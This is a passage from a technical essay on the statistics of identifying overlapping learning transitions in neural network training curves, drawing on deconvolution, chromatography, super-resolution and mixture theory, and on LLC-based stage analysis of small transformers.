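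The threshold depends on the shape of the pulse. A logistic pulse has a standard deviation of about 1.81 widths, so the threshold of 2.63 widths is only 1.45 standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, two logistic pulses show separate peaks at a smaller separation than two Gaussian pulses because they have sharper tops and longer tails.

Just above the threshold, the dip is too shallow to be much use. When the sigmoids are three widths apart, it is only 2% of the peak height, and at four widths it is 22%. If the noise at each checkpoint is 1% of the total change, a slope calculated from two checkpoints one width apart has an error about four times as large as the three-width dip. The problem is similar for samples from two normal distributions. In the simulations of *Evaluating Spacing Tests of Multi-Modality* (2026), the dip disappears at a separation of 2.0, but one of the tests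 identifies both modes only above about 3.0.

Transitions of unequal size must be farther apart than equal ones to produce two peaks. If one is twice the size of the other and their widths are equal, two peaks appear only when the transitions are more than 3.8 widths apart. A small transition near a large one may therefore produce a shoulder instead of a peak.

### Smaller starting weights separate the modes

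In the linear network, the gap between two modes depends on the size of the starting weights. A mode's width, 1/(2q), doesn't depend on a₀, but its centre moves later as a₀ shrinks, and the weaker mode moves further. For small a₀, each tenfold reduction increases the gap between modes of strengths q₁ and q₂ by

ln 10 × (1/(2q₂) − 1/(2q₁)).

For strengths of 1 and 0.8, this is about half a width. The table shows the effect on the rate of change of the two modes' combined strength.

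| Starting size a₀ | Centre of the stronger mode | Centre of the weaker mode | Gap in average widths | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10.4 | 12.8 | 4.4 | 2 |

At a₀ = 10⁻⁶ the gap is larger than 2.63 widths, but there is still only one peak. The weaker mode's pulse is 25% wider and 64% as high, so a second peak appears only when the gap reaches about 3.5 average widths, which happens when a₀ falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

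The effect remains on a logarithmic time axis. As a₀ shrinks, the distance between the centres on that axis approaches a fixed value, ln(q₁/q₂), while both transitions become narrower. The same two modes in the same data can therefore look like one stage or two, depending on how the experimenter initialises the network.

### Fitting transitions that share a peak

A curve whose slope has a single peak can still contain two transitions. An analyst can fit one sigmoid and then two, and check whether the second improves the fit by more than noise would. The more closely one sigmoid can match the pair, the harder the two are to separate.

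Suppose first that the analyst knows the width of each transition, perhaps from other runs. For two transitions that each account for half of the total change, a Taylor expansion around the midpoint gives

½σ(x − d/2) + ½σ(x + d/2) ≈ σ(x) + (d²/8)σ″(x).

The second term is the gap between the pair and a single sigmoid of the same width. At d = 1, the gap is at most about 1.2% of the total change, and it shrinks as the square of the separation. The number of checkpoints needed to detect the gap grows as one over the gap squared, so halving the separation cuts the gap to about a quarter and requires about 16 times as many checkpoints.

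Usually the width is unknown, and a single wider sigmoid can absorb much of the gap. With Gaussian pulses, it absorbs the whole second-order term. Let Φ be the S-curve whose slope is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Then

Φ″(x) = −xΦ′(x),

and widening Φ slightly also changes it by a multiple of −xΦ′(x). What remains is proportional to the fourth power of the separation, so halving the separation requires about 256 times as many checkpoints.

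With logistic pulses, the match isn't exact. In that case

σ″(x) = −tanh(x/2)σ′(x),

while widening changes the curve by a multiple of −xσ′(x). The functions tanh(x/2) and x are nearly proportional near the centre but separate further out. A second-order remainder survives, but it is only about a seventh as large as the gap with a known width.

The next table gives the largest difference between the pair and the best single curve, as a percentage of the total change. Separation is in standard deviations of one pulse so that the two shapes are comparable.

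| Separation | Logistic, width known | Logistic, width free | Gaussian, width known | Gaussian, width free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 0.11% |
| ½ | 1.0% | 0.14% | 0.75% | 0.008% |

For transitions one width apart with 1% noise, knowing the width cuts the number of checkpoints needed from well over 500 to about 17, provided the analyst also knows the levels before and after the change.

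The surviving logistic remainder can reveal a second transition only if each real transition is logistic to within a fraction of a percent. A single transition with a Gaussian pulse differs from the best logistic curve by about 1% of its size, which is more than the 0.6% produced by two logistic transitions one standard deviation apart. With precise data, an analyst who assumed logistic transitions would mistake this single transition for several.

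The linear network is a more realistic example. Because the loss from one mode is the square of a sigmoid, it falls faster towards the end than at the start. The best single sigmoid differs from this curve by nearly 2% of the total fall. Two sigmoids would fit better, although there is only one mode. An analyst who knew the network was linear could fit the squared curve instead, but there is no comparable formula for a language model.

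A second sigmoid needs evidence beyond the fit, as it did for the word-learning curves that plateaued partway. That evidence could be the width of one transition, known from a run in which it occurred alone, or another measurement that responds to only one of the two. Without such evidence, it is safer to repeat the fit with several plausible pulse shapes and check whether the second transition still appears.

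### Blind deconvolution

The same problem arises when a curve contains a large number of transitions. Wang and colleagues write the rate of loss reduction as a combination of two functions. The learning-time spectrum p(τ) describes how many transitions are centred at each moment, and the learning pulse g describes how the loss falls during one of them. If all transitions have the same pulse, the overall rate of loss reduction at time t is

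R(t) = ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ.

This operation is a convolution, which places a copy of the pulse at every transition's centre and adds the copies. If the pulse is known, the analyst can try to recover the spectrum by deconvolution, although this amplifies noise, especially when many transitions overlap. If neither the pulse nor the spectrum is known, the problem is blind deconvolution, which may not have a unique answer even with perfect data.

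Gaussian curves give the simplest example. When a Gaussian spectrum is convolved with a Gaussian pulse, their variances add. Suppose the rate of loss reduction is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5,000 steps. Exactly the same curve could come from a pulse with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps and a spectrum with a standard deviation of 4,000, from the reverse, or from a single transition with a standard deviation of 5,000 steps.

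Logistic curves have an exact counterpart. *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data* (Parzen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2011) builds on a result in medical statistics that Wang and Louis published in 2003. In this setting, each patient's chance of some outcome follows a steep logistic curve, and the curves are shifted relative to one another. If the shifts follow what is called the bridge distribution, the average over patients is also exactly logistic, but shallower.

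Translated to training, a sigmoid of width s can be the average of many sigmoids of width φs, for any φ between 0 and 1. For φ = ½, the required learning-time spectrum is

p(τ) = 1 / (πs cosh(τ/s)).

Here τ is the distance from the centre of the combined curve. The hidden transitions are half as wide as the visible one, and their centres have a standard deviation of about 1.6s, more than three times the width of each hidden transition. The combined curve alone cannot distinguish them from a single transition in which everything changes together.

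This doesn't contradict Sussmann's theorem, because the theorem covers finite sums and the bridge distribution spreads the centres continuously. But a finite sum can come very close. Fifteen sigmoids of width s/2, with centres spaced s apart and sizes proportional to 1/cosh(τ/s), match the single sigmoid to within 0.1% of the total change.

Individual curves can resolve the ambiguity. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) points out that the average depends only on the combined slope, while φ separately controls how much individuals vary. Repeated measurements of the same individuals therefore carry information about φ that the average lacks. Similarly, Wang and colleagues estimate the pulse and the spectrum from sigmoids fitted to single tokens, not from the total loss.

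If the spectrum is much wider than the pulse, each pulse covers only a short part of the spectrum, so R(t) has nearly the same shape as p(t). From the total curve alone, the analyst can then get a good estimate of when learning happened, but can tell almost nothing about how wide the individual transitions were.

A smooth curve may reveal little about what produced it. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measured how AI agents' scores improved as they worked on 134 long tasks for 12 hours or more. The agents were improving during a task, not during training, but the statistical problem is the same. Individual curves ranged from steady gains to long plateaus and sudden jumps, while their average was smooth. The team fitted several curves to the averages and compared their typical errors, measured in points on a 100-point scale.

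| Fitted curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Logistic in log time | 0.390 |
| Gaussian S-curve in log time | 0.398 |
| Gompertz (asymmetric) in log time | 0.402 |
| Weibull in ordinary time | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The data clearly favour an S-curve over a straight line, but the four S-curves fit almost equally well. The team acknowledges that the choice between them "cannot rest on fit" and prefers the logistic curve because of a proposed mechanism. In their model, what an agent has already achieved helps it achieve the rest, so the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the attainable score reached so far. This is the equation for a mode in the linear network, except that it uses log time.

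The Gaussian S-curve would instead arise if the agent worked through many items whose difficulty followed a bell curve in log time, with no item helping with any other. In the convolution, the curve's width would then come from the spectrum, rather than from the pulse as in the logistic mechanism.

To support their mechanism, the team compared one continuous 12-hour run with six independent two-hour attempts on 17 tasks. The continuous runs scored 43.0 on average, against 36.1 for the best of the six attempts. This is good evidence that progress builds on earlier progress, but it doesn't show that this process causes the width of the average curve. The derivation also assumes that the tasks have nearly the same midpoint and speed. The team notes that if the midpoints are widely spread, the average becomes a convolution of shifted curves, and its fitted slope partly reflects the mix of tasks.

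## How many overlapping transitions are too many?

Two well-separated transitions appear as distinct pulses in a rate curve, but thousands can blend into a curve that looks smooth. Whether individual transitions remain visible depends on how many are under way at once, how regularly they are spaced, and how noisy the measurements are.

### Overlap density

Overlap density, written ρ, is the average number of transitions that start per unit of training time, r, multiplied by the width s of one transition:

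ρ = r × s.

The overlap density has no units, so it works on a linear or a logarithmic axis, as long as r and s use the same one. Since a transition takes about 4.4 widths to rise from 10% to 90%, an overlap density of 1 means that about 4.4 transitions are in that range at any moment.

Suppose that transitions occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant rate. The chance that a stretch of length d contains no centre is then exp(−rd). A transition has no neighbour within distance d if the stretches before and after it are both empty, which has probability

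exp(−rd) × exp(−rd) = exp(−2rd).

Two equal transitions produce separate peaks only if they are more than 2.63 widths apart. If we set d to this distance, 2.63s, the share of transitions that are isolated is exp(−5.27ρ).

The table applies this to a run of 143,000 steps, the length of a Pythia run, on a logarithmic axis. It assumes that every transition has a width of 0.3 in ln t, so the run is about 40 widths long.

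| Overlap density | Transitions in the run | Share standing alone | Number standing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 59% | 2.3 |
| 0.19 | 7.5 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 |

The number of transitions standing alone peaks at a density of 0.19. Above that density, each extra transition hides more standalone transitions than it adds. These figures are optimistic because transitions of unequal size must be farther apart to be distinguished. If the required distance is 3.8 widths, as it is when one transition is twice the size of the other, the share standing alone at a density of 0.1 falls from 59% to 47%.

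The formula relies on the strong assumption that transitions are placed at random. If they were evenly spaced, all of them would be more than 2.63 widths apart at densities below 0.38, and none would be at higher densities. If learning one thing triggered several others, the transitions would bunch together and fewer would stand alone than the formula predicts.

### Peak overlap in chromatography

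Chemists have the same problem in chromatography. They send a mixture through a column, each substance comes out after its own delay, and a detector records it as a peak. In *Statistical theory of component overlap in multicomponent chromatograms* (1983), Davis and Giddings worked out how often the peaks merge.

They start from the peak capacity, the number of evenly spaced peaks that would fit in the record. Let α be the number of substances divided by this capacity. If the substances come out at random times, the number of single-substance peaks is α·exp(−2α) times the capacity. This reaches its maximum of 1/(2e), or 18% of the capacity, at α = ½. The total number of peaks, including merged ones, is α·exp(−α) times the capacity, which is at most 1/e, or 37% of the capacity.

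The run in the table has a capacity of about 15 peaks, so it can show fewer than three isolated transitions on average, however many it contains. For any one substance to have a 90% chance of being isolated, about 95% of the record must be empty. In training, this corresponds to the first row of the table, where transitions are 50 widths apart on average.

In Chromatography Online, Schure and Davis review the theory and illustrate it with a simulated mixture of 100 substances. A very efficient column produced 94 visible peaks. A column that made each peak about 4.5 times as wide produced 66, many of which contained two or more substances.

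Early researchers hoped to use the theory in reverse, to estimate the number of substances from the number of peaks. Schure and Davis write that this hope is largely unfulfilled, because the estimate depends on how the substances are spaced, which chemists rarely know.

Training has the same difficulty, and crowding adds another. In a dense record, the peaks are chance clusters of transitions, and their number stops growing as more transitions are added. For many equal logistic pulses at random times, Rice's formula for the peaks of a random signal gives about 0.13 peaks per width. The 40-width run would therefore show about five peaks whether it contained 40 transitions or 400, even without noise.

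### How the pulse blurs fine detail

The rate of loss reduction is the learning-time spectrum blurred by the learning pulse. To see how much detail survives, suppose the spectrum contains a ripple, so that slightly more transitions occur at some times than at others:

p(τ) = p₀ [1 + A cos(wτ)].

Here w is the ripple's angular frequency, which is 2π divided by its period. After convolution with a logistic pulse of width s, the ripple has the same frequency but a smaller amplitude. The factor is the Fourier transform of the pulse:

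πws / sinh(πws).

For fast ripples, this is close to 2πws·exp(−πws), so it falls exponentially with frequency.

| Period of the ripple | Reduction in amplitude |
|---|---|
| 8 widths | 2.4-fold |
| 4 widths | 14-fold |
| 2 widths | 980-fold |
| 1 width | 9.5 million-fold |

If an analyst can barely detect a ripple with a period of four widths, detecting one with a period of two widths requires about 70 times less noise. If errors are independent, achieving that takes about 4,800 times as many checkpoints. A Gaussian pulse with the same standard deviation blurs the ripples even more, shrinking the four-width ripple 58-fold and the two-width ripple 11 million-fold.

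Deconvolution amplifies each frequency by as much as the blur weakened it, and amplifies the noise at that frequency equally, so above some cutoff frequency the result is nearly all noise.

The blur also affects how much we can learn from a successful reconstruction. Wang and colleagues fitted the tokens of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens and found a heavy-tailed spectrum, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. When they gave all tokens the same average pulse and convolved it with this spectrum, the result closely matched the measured rate of loss reduction.

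This is good evidence for the broad shape of the spectrum but almost none for features narrower than a few widths, because a spectrum with a strong two-width ripple would have produced nearly the same curve. The evidence for finer timing comes from the individual token fits. The heavy tail also means that transitions overlap more at some points in training than at others. If the pulse keeps roughly the same width in steps, they overlap most early on.

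### A power law of modes

The deep linear network gives an example in which every transition is known exactly. Suppose its modes have strengths 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so that mode k has strength 1/k, and all start at a₀ = 10⁻⁶. By the formula for this network, mode k has width k/2 and centre

τₖ = (k/2) ln(10⁶/k − 1).

The centres are at times 6.9, 13.1, 19.1, 24.9, 30.5 and so on. Later modes overlap more on both linear and logarithmic time axes. In ordinary time, the centres are almost evenly spaced, but each transition is wider than the last. On a logarithmic axis, the widths are nearly constant, at about 0.07 to 0.08, but the gaps between centres shrink.

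The next table shows how visible each gap is in a plot of the rate of change of the modes' combined strength against ln t. The dip is how far the curve falls between two neighbouring peaks, as a percentage of the lower peak.

| Neighbouring modes | Ratio of their centres | Gap in average widths | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.90 | 8.6 | 87% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.45 | 4.8 | 38% |
| 3 and 4 | 1.30 | 3.3 | 10% |
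| 4 and 5 | 1.23 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 5 and 6 | 1.18 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

The first four modes are clearly visible and the fifth is marginal. After that, the curve is almost flat, although each mode still has its own sharp sigmoid.

Modes 4 and 5 have a slight dip between them even though they are less than 2.63 widths apart, because that threshold applies to an isolated pair. These modes are part of a nearly regular row, and a regular row of pulses always leaves some ripple. At a spacing of 2.5 widths, the pulse shrinks the ripple about 160-fold, which leaves a dip roughly the size of the one in the table.

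Smaller starting weights make more modes visible, but the number grows slowly. With a₀ = 10⁻¹², about nine or ten are visible, so squaring the starting size only doubles the count. The analyst also needs closely spaced checkpoints. Checkpoints saved each time the step count doubles would be too sparse to show even the gap between the first two modes, whose centres differ by a factor of 1.9.

### Several transitions in a cluster

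Counting peaks is a crude method, and a fit can sometimes separate transitions that share a peak. The theory of super-resolution, which deals with recovering details finer than an instrument's blur, describes the limits on how well any method can separate them.

The standard problem has several point sources on a line, each with a position and a strength. The observer sees their Fourier transform only up to a cutoff frequency Ω, with an error of at most ε at each frequency. In training, each source corresponds to a transition, its position to the transition's centre, and its strength to the transition's size. A logistic pulse weakens high frequencies gradually, with no sharp cutoff, so the theorems describe how the difficulty grows but don't give exact limits for a training curve.

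In *Super-resolution of near-colliding point sources* (2019), Batenkov, Goldman and Yomdin trace the question to a 1992 theorem by David Donoho. Donoho assumed that the sources lie on a grid of spacing Δ, with fewer than one source per unit of length on average and at most d in any stretch of length d. The worst-case error in their strengths is then proportional to ε/(ΩΔ)^α, with α between 2d − 1 and 2d + 1. Later work showed that the exponent is 2d − 1 when there are only d sources in total.

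Batenkov and colleagues drop the grid. They assume a known number of sources whose strengths lie within fixed bounds. Of these, p form a tight, roughly evenly spaced cluster, and the rest are far from the cluster and from one another. To resolve a cluster with spacing Δ, the noise must be below a level of order

(ΩΔ)^(2p−1).

Halving the spacing therefore requires 8 times less noise for two sources, 32 times less for three and 128 times less for four. The observer can still locate sources outside the cluster about as accurately as if the cluster were not there, so overlapping transitions early in training need not prevent the analysis of an isolated later one.

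It is slightly easier to count the sources than to locate them. Liu, He and Ammari (2022), in *A mathematical theory of resolution limits for super-resolution of positive sources*, consider n positive sources within a short interval, with noise of at most σ at each frequency and strengths of at least m. The minimum spacing at which an observer can always rule out a smaller number of sources lies between

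(2/e)/Ω × (σ/m)^(1/(2n−2)) and 2πe/Ω × (σ/m)^(1/(2n−2)).

The two bounds differ by a factor of 23 but have the same exponent. For two sources, the tolerable noise is proportional to the square of the spacing. This agrees with the earlier result for two sigmoids of known width, where halving the separation required 16 times as many checkpoints. Halving the spacing requires 256 times as many checkpoints for three sources and 4,096 times as many for four.

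Liu and colleagues prove that the exponent doesn't improve even if we know that every transition lowers the loss, so that all the strengths have the same sign. *Super-resolution of positive near-colliding point sources* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for the errors in position and strength.

### What the theory of mixtures adds

Statisticians study a closely related problem with finite mixtures, which are distributions made by combining a few simpler ones. The rate-of-change curve of several transitions is a mixture of their pulses when scaled to an area of one. In the statisticians' problem, the data are n independent draws from the mixture instead of a noisy curve, but the same exponents should apply to the curve if its noise falls as 1/√n.

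Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, explain the difficulty through moments, meaning averages of powers of the positions. Suppose two groups of transitions lie close to the same point. A Taylor expansion shows that the size of the gap between their curves depends on the first moment that differs. They give this example, where h is a small distance:

- Half of the change is at −2h and half at 2h.
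- Four fifths of the change is at −h and one fifth at 4h.

One curve is the sum of two equal sigmoids centred at −2h and 2h. Another has 80% of its change in a sigmoid centred at −h and 20% in one centred at 4h, with all the sigmoids equally wide. Weighted by size, the centres have mean 0 and variance 4h² in both cases. Their third moments are 0 and 12h³, so the curves differ only by terms of order h³ and higher. When h is a quarter of a width, the sigmoids are one width apart in the first curve and 1.25 widths apart in the second, but the curves differ by at most about 0.4% of the total change. An analyst who knew the width and number of transitions could still be unable to tell an even split from an 80:20 one.

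With more transitions, different sets of transitions can match in more of their moments. Heinrich and Kahn prove that if there are at most m components, the worst-case error from n independent draws shrinks as n^(−1/(4m−2)). They assume a bounded range of positions and components from a smooth, known family with one unknown parameter each, such as pulses of known shape and width. Three components within a distance δ of one another require δ⁻¹⁰ draws, up to a constant, for an error of δ. Moving them ten times closer can multiply the number of draws needed by 10¹⁰.

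Whether the analyst knows the widths matters as much as the number of components. Hardt and Price (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians*, let each component have its own unknown mean and variance, and assume only that neither has a negligible share of the mixture. According to *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020), Wu and Yang in 2019 solved the intermediate case, in which the two components have the same unknown variance.

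| Two Gaussian components | Worst-case error in position | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Known widths | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| One unknown width for both | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| A separate unknown width for each | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |

Hardt and Price show that, for k components with separate unknown widths, reaching an error of ε requires at least on the order of ε^(−(6k−2)) draws. With three components, halving the error can therefore take 65,536 times as much data.

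These are worst cases. Hardt and Price show that if the two means are separated by at least a fixed number of standard deviations, halving the error takes only four times as much data. Heinrich and Kahn similarly show that for any fixed mixture, the error eventually shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). But this only begins once there are enough data to separate the components. Before then, a standard error that assumes this rate can be far too small.

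### "At least three" but not "at most three"

Even a precise curve can't put an upper limit on the number of transitions without further assumptions, because adding a hundred transitions, each with a millionth of the total change, makes no detectable difference to any realistic record. But one can sometimes rule out small numbers, because no model curve with so few transitions fits the data closely enough.

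Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) made this asymmetry precise for features such as the number of peaks in an unknown distribution. An arbitrarily small change in the distribution can add peaks, but a small enough change can't remove an existing one. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally not that it has at most three.

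Donoho's procedure builds a region that contains the true distribution with 95% probability, then finds the fewest peaks that any distribution in that region has. The true distribution has at least that many peaks whenever it lies in the region, so the lower bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

For a training curve, the analyst would build a 95% confidence band that allows for correlated errors, then look for the smallest K for which some sum of K sigmoids stays inside the band. The conclusion that there are at least K transitions holds only if the assumed pulse shape is right.

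The same asymmetry arises when people use a sample to count species or other classes, because the sample may always have missed rare ones. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, show that confidence intervals for the number of classes must be one-sided.

Setting an upper limit on the number of transitions requires an extra assumption. If every transition lowers the loss and the analyst counts only those responsible for at least 5% of the total fall, there can't be more than 20. This limit comes from the definition, but it may be enough for practical purposes.

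The result also depends on what counts as success. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) show that it is possible to decide whether a distribution has a single peak if success means that a rule, updating its answer as data arrive, makes only finitely many mistakes. Such a rule eventually settles on the right answer, but the analyst can't tell when that has happened, so the rule is of little help with a finished training run.

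### Choosing the number of transitions

In practice, analysts often choose the number of sigmoids with an information criterion such as BIC, which scores each model as

log(maximum likelihood) − (d/2) log n,

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Each extra sigmoid adds a centre, a width and a size, so with 154 checkpoints it must raise the log-likelihood by about 7.6.

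The derivation of BIC's penalty assumes that the likelihood has a single rounded peak. This does not hold when an extra sigmoid shrinks to nothing or merges with another. If its fitted size is zero, its centre and width have no effect on the curve. If it coincides with another sigmoid, only their total size affects the curve. In both cases the likelihood has a ridge along which many parameter values fit equally well.

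Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, measured the effect for a mixture of two normal distributions with known variances. This model has three parameters, so the BIC penalty is 1.5 log n. Simulations agreed with this penalty when the data came from two components, but when the data came from only one, the correct penalty was 0.75 log n in theory and about 0.81 log n in the simulations. With 100 observations, the BIC penalty is 6.9 and the theoretical penalty is 3.5, so BIC can favour too few components.

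Their corrected criterion averages the penalties that would apply if the true model had various smaller numbers of components. They note that ordinary BIC still finds the right number in many such problems, given enough data. For sums of sigmoids fitted to a training curve, the correct penalty would have to be calculated separately.

Ordinary significance tests can err in the other direction, detecting transitions that aren't there. The extra sigmoid can be placed anywhere along the run, which gives it many chances to fit noise, so the improvement in fit doesn't follow the usual chi-squared distribution. Correlated errors make false detections even more likely.

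A safer check is to simulate the procedure. The analyst fits K sigmoids to the real curve, generates many artificial curves from this fit with realistic correlated noise, and fits both K and K + 1 sigmoids to each. If the extra sigmoid improves the fit to the real curve much more than it improves the fits to the artificial ones, K sigmoids with that noise don't explain the data. This protects against noise but not against a wrong pulse shape. To check for that, the analyst also needs to generate artificial curves with a different pulse shape.

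### What "no method can separate them" means

A claim that no method can separate two transitions only makes sense for a stated type of data, noise level and class of models, and it usually concerns the worst case within that class. Changing any of these can change the limit.

New measurements can help a great deal. In chromatography, when the number of substances equals the peak capacity, a given substance has only a 14% chance of standing alone on one column. With five columns that separate the substances in independent ways, it has a 52% chance of standing alone on at least one. This gain depends on the columns being independent. A second training run with a new seed helps less, because models tend to learn things in broadly the same order.

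Lower noise helps too, at least for a small number of sources. *Algorithmic Foundations for the Diffraction Limit* (Chen and Moitra, 2020) studies the blurred images of stars in a telescope. It proves that, with enough light, one can locate any fixed number of stars at any spacing. In one example, two stars are separated by a tenth of the Abbe limit, the distance physicists long regarded as the smallest resolvable. With enough photons, their combined image is visibly different from that of one star.

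With many stars, there is a threshold in how far apart they must be. If they are closer than about 1.15 times the Abbe limit, the number of photons needed to tell them apart can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of stars. If they are farther apart than about 1.53 times the limit, it grows only polynomially. Chen and Moitra know the shape of the blur from physics, a large advantage over someone who has to guess the shape of a learning pulse.

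Prior knowledge can change the limit without any new data, as knowing the widths does for two Gaussian pulses.

Changing the experiment so that the transitions move apart is often the best option. Heinrich and Kahn recommend this to experimentalists even if it means collecting far less data. By their δ⁻¹⁰ rule, doubling the distances between three close transitions helps about as much as collecting a thousand times as many observations.

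## What does principal-component analysis of model outputs reveal about stages?

A single loss curve can hide transitions that more measurements would separate. A language model provides millions of measurements, because it assigns a value to every possible next token at every position in a text. Principal-component analysis (PCA) condenses them into a few curves. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for stage boundaries in the shapes of these curves in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on the small language model. The curves' shapes can reflect real stages, but training without distinct stages can produce very similar ones.

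### From outputs to a curve

Hoogland and colleagues call the method essential dynamics, a name from the study of proteins. Researchers there simulate a protein's atoms and apply PCA to snapshots of their positions. As *Principal component and clustering analysis on molecular dynamics data* explains, the leading components describe atoms moving together, and these motions are often essential to what the protein does. For a neural network, checkpoints replace the snapshots and outputs replace the positions. The procedure has five steps:

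1. Choose a fixed set of inputs and run every checkpoint on them.
2. Stack all the outputs of a checkpoint into one long vector. With 1,000 token positions and a vocabulary of 5,000, it has 5 million entries.
3. Subtract the average vector and find the direction in which the checkpoints vary most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on.
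4. Project each checkpoint onto the first three components, which gives it three scores.
5. Smooth the scores over training and plot them against each other in pairs.

An analyst doesn't need to know in advance what the model is learning, as one would to measure its skill at bigrams.

A turn in such a plot might mark a stage boundary. Suppose a model goes through two sharp transitions with signatures at right angles, for example because each changes outputs that the other leaves alone. The trajectory moves along the first signature, stops, then moves along the second. The corner of this L-shaped path corresponds to the period between the two transitions.

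### Circles, vertices and forms

Real trajectories mostly bend smoothly, so Hoogland and colleagues look for two geometric features. One is a cusp, where the trajectory stops and can suddenly change direction. Formally, its first and second derivatives are both zero at that point.

The other is a vertex. At each point of a smooth curve, one circle fits best, matching the curve's position, direction and curvature. This is the osculating circle, and it usually changes from point to point. At a vertex it momentarily stops changing, so the curve follows a single circle unusually closely. For example, the curve (t, 1 − t²) has a vertex at t = 0. Its squared distance from the point (0, ½) is

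t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴,

which hardly changes while t is small.

A form consists of a moment in training and a point Q in the three-dimensional space of scores. At that moment, each of the three plots must have either a vertex whose circle is centred on Q or a cusp at Q.

Q also stands for a set of outputs, so Hoogland and colleagues interpret a form as a function that the model approaches, circles for a while and then leaves. They suggest this might happen when some inputs have an easy but imperfect shortcut. The model would learn the shortcut quickly, then get no closer to it while still improving on other inputs. The overall loss would keep falling, so a form could mark a boundary that the loss curve doesn't show.

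### Stages from the local learning coefficient

To have something to compare the forms with, Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by another method. They tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how many directions in weight space matter near the current weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

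V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. If the loss rises quadratically in d directions, each direction allows a range proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes only ¼, and a direction with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A higher LLC therefore means a more complex model.

The exact LLC of a neural network is out of reach, so they estimate it by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint w\*, they take many noisy steps that favour low loss but stay near w\*, and compute

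λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If most nearby weights are about as good as w\*, the estimate is low.

They place stage boundaries where the curve of the local learning coefficient (LLC) levels off. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, in which most of the posterior probability lies in the region of weight space with the lowest value of nℓ + λ log n. Here n is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss, and λ is the LLC, which measures the region's complexity. With few examples, the favored region can be a simple one with fairly high loss, but as n grows, a more complex and accurate region becomes favored. The theory applies to ordinary training only by analogy. It also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, which most checkpoints are not at, and the 2024 version acknowledges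 that the method goes beyond what the theory justifies.

They studied two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One was the small language model from the running example. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its context. Each of its inputs was a list of pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule, and it had to predict y for the next x. Both training runs divided into five stages. The table lists each form with the boundary it is supposed to support, except for the form at step 168,900, which falls inside a stage.

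| Model | End of stage (step) | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development | Form (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams | None |
| Language | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases | 7,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | First half of the induction circuit | None |
| Language | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Second half of the induction circuit | 17,700 |
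| Language | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None found | None |
| Regression | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicting the average answer, zero | 2,500 |
| Regression | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Using the examples in the context | 34,500 |
| Regression | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Getting worse on unusually large inputs | 106,100 |
| Regression | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalisation weights shrinking to zero | 168,900 |
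| Regression | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | None found | None |

The large changes in LLC are convincing, since separate measurements of behaviour and internal structure changed in the same periods. The regression model also went through the same five stages with each of five seeds. The small changes are less certain. Repeated LLC estimates for the regression model had a standard deviation of about 4.2, more than the change of 3.6 in its last stage. Reusing the same random numbers at every checkpoint probably cancels part of this error, but it's unclear how much.

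The LLC is a single curve, so the earlier limits on separating transitions apply to it too. They are stricter here because, to separate two rises, the slope has to fall almost to zero between them rather than just dip. If a rise overlaps with a fall, the boundary is easier to find because the slope has to cross zero.

The forms match some stage boundaries better than others. In the language model, both forms are within 8% of a boundary, but the other two boundaries have no matching form. Two times chosen at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 900 and 50,000 would both be that close only about 2% of the time, though this figure overstates the evidence for a match because the 8% threshold was taken from the data. In the regression model, one form occurs at two and a half times the step number of its boundary, and two occur about 15% earlier than theirs. Hoogland and colleagues suggest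 that the form at step 168,900 may mark a further substage.

The 2025 journal version keeps the LLC stages but leaves out essential dynamics and forms. Hoogland and colleagues warn that stage boundaries may be less clear in larger models, where they "expect that these qualitative changes may be more gradual", though still with brief pauses between them. They add that the resolution of the boundaries "depends on the density of checkpoints" and on the precision of the LLC estimates.

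### A random walk also has turning points

The main objection to essential dynamics is that PCA produces smooth, regular curves even for a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the shape of these curves.

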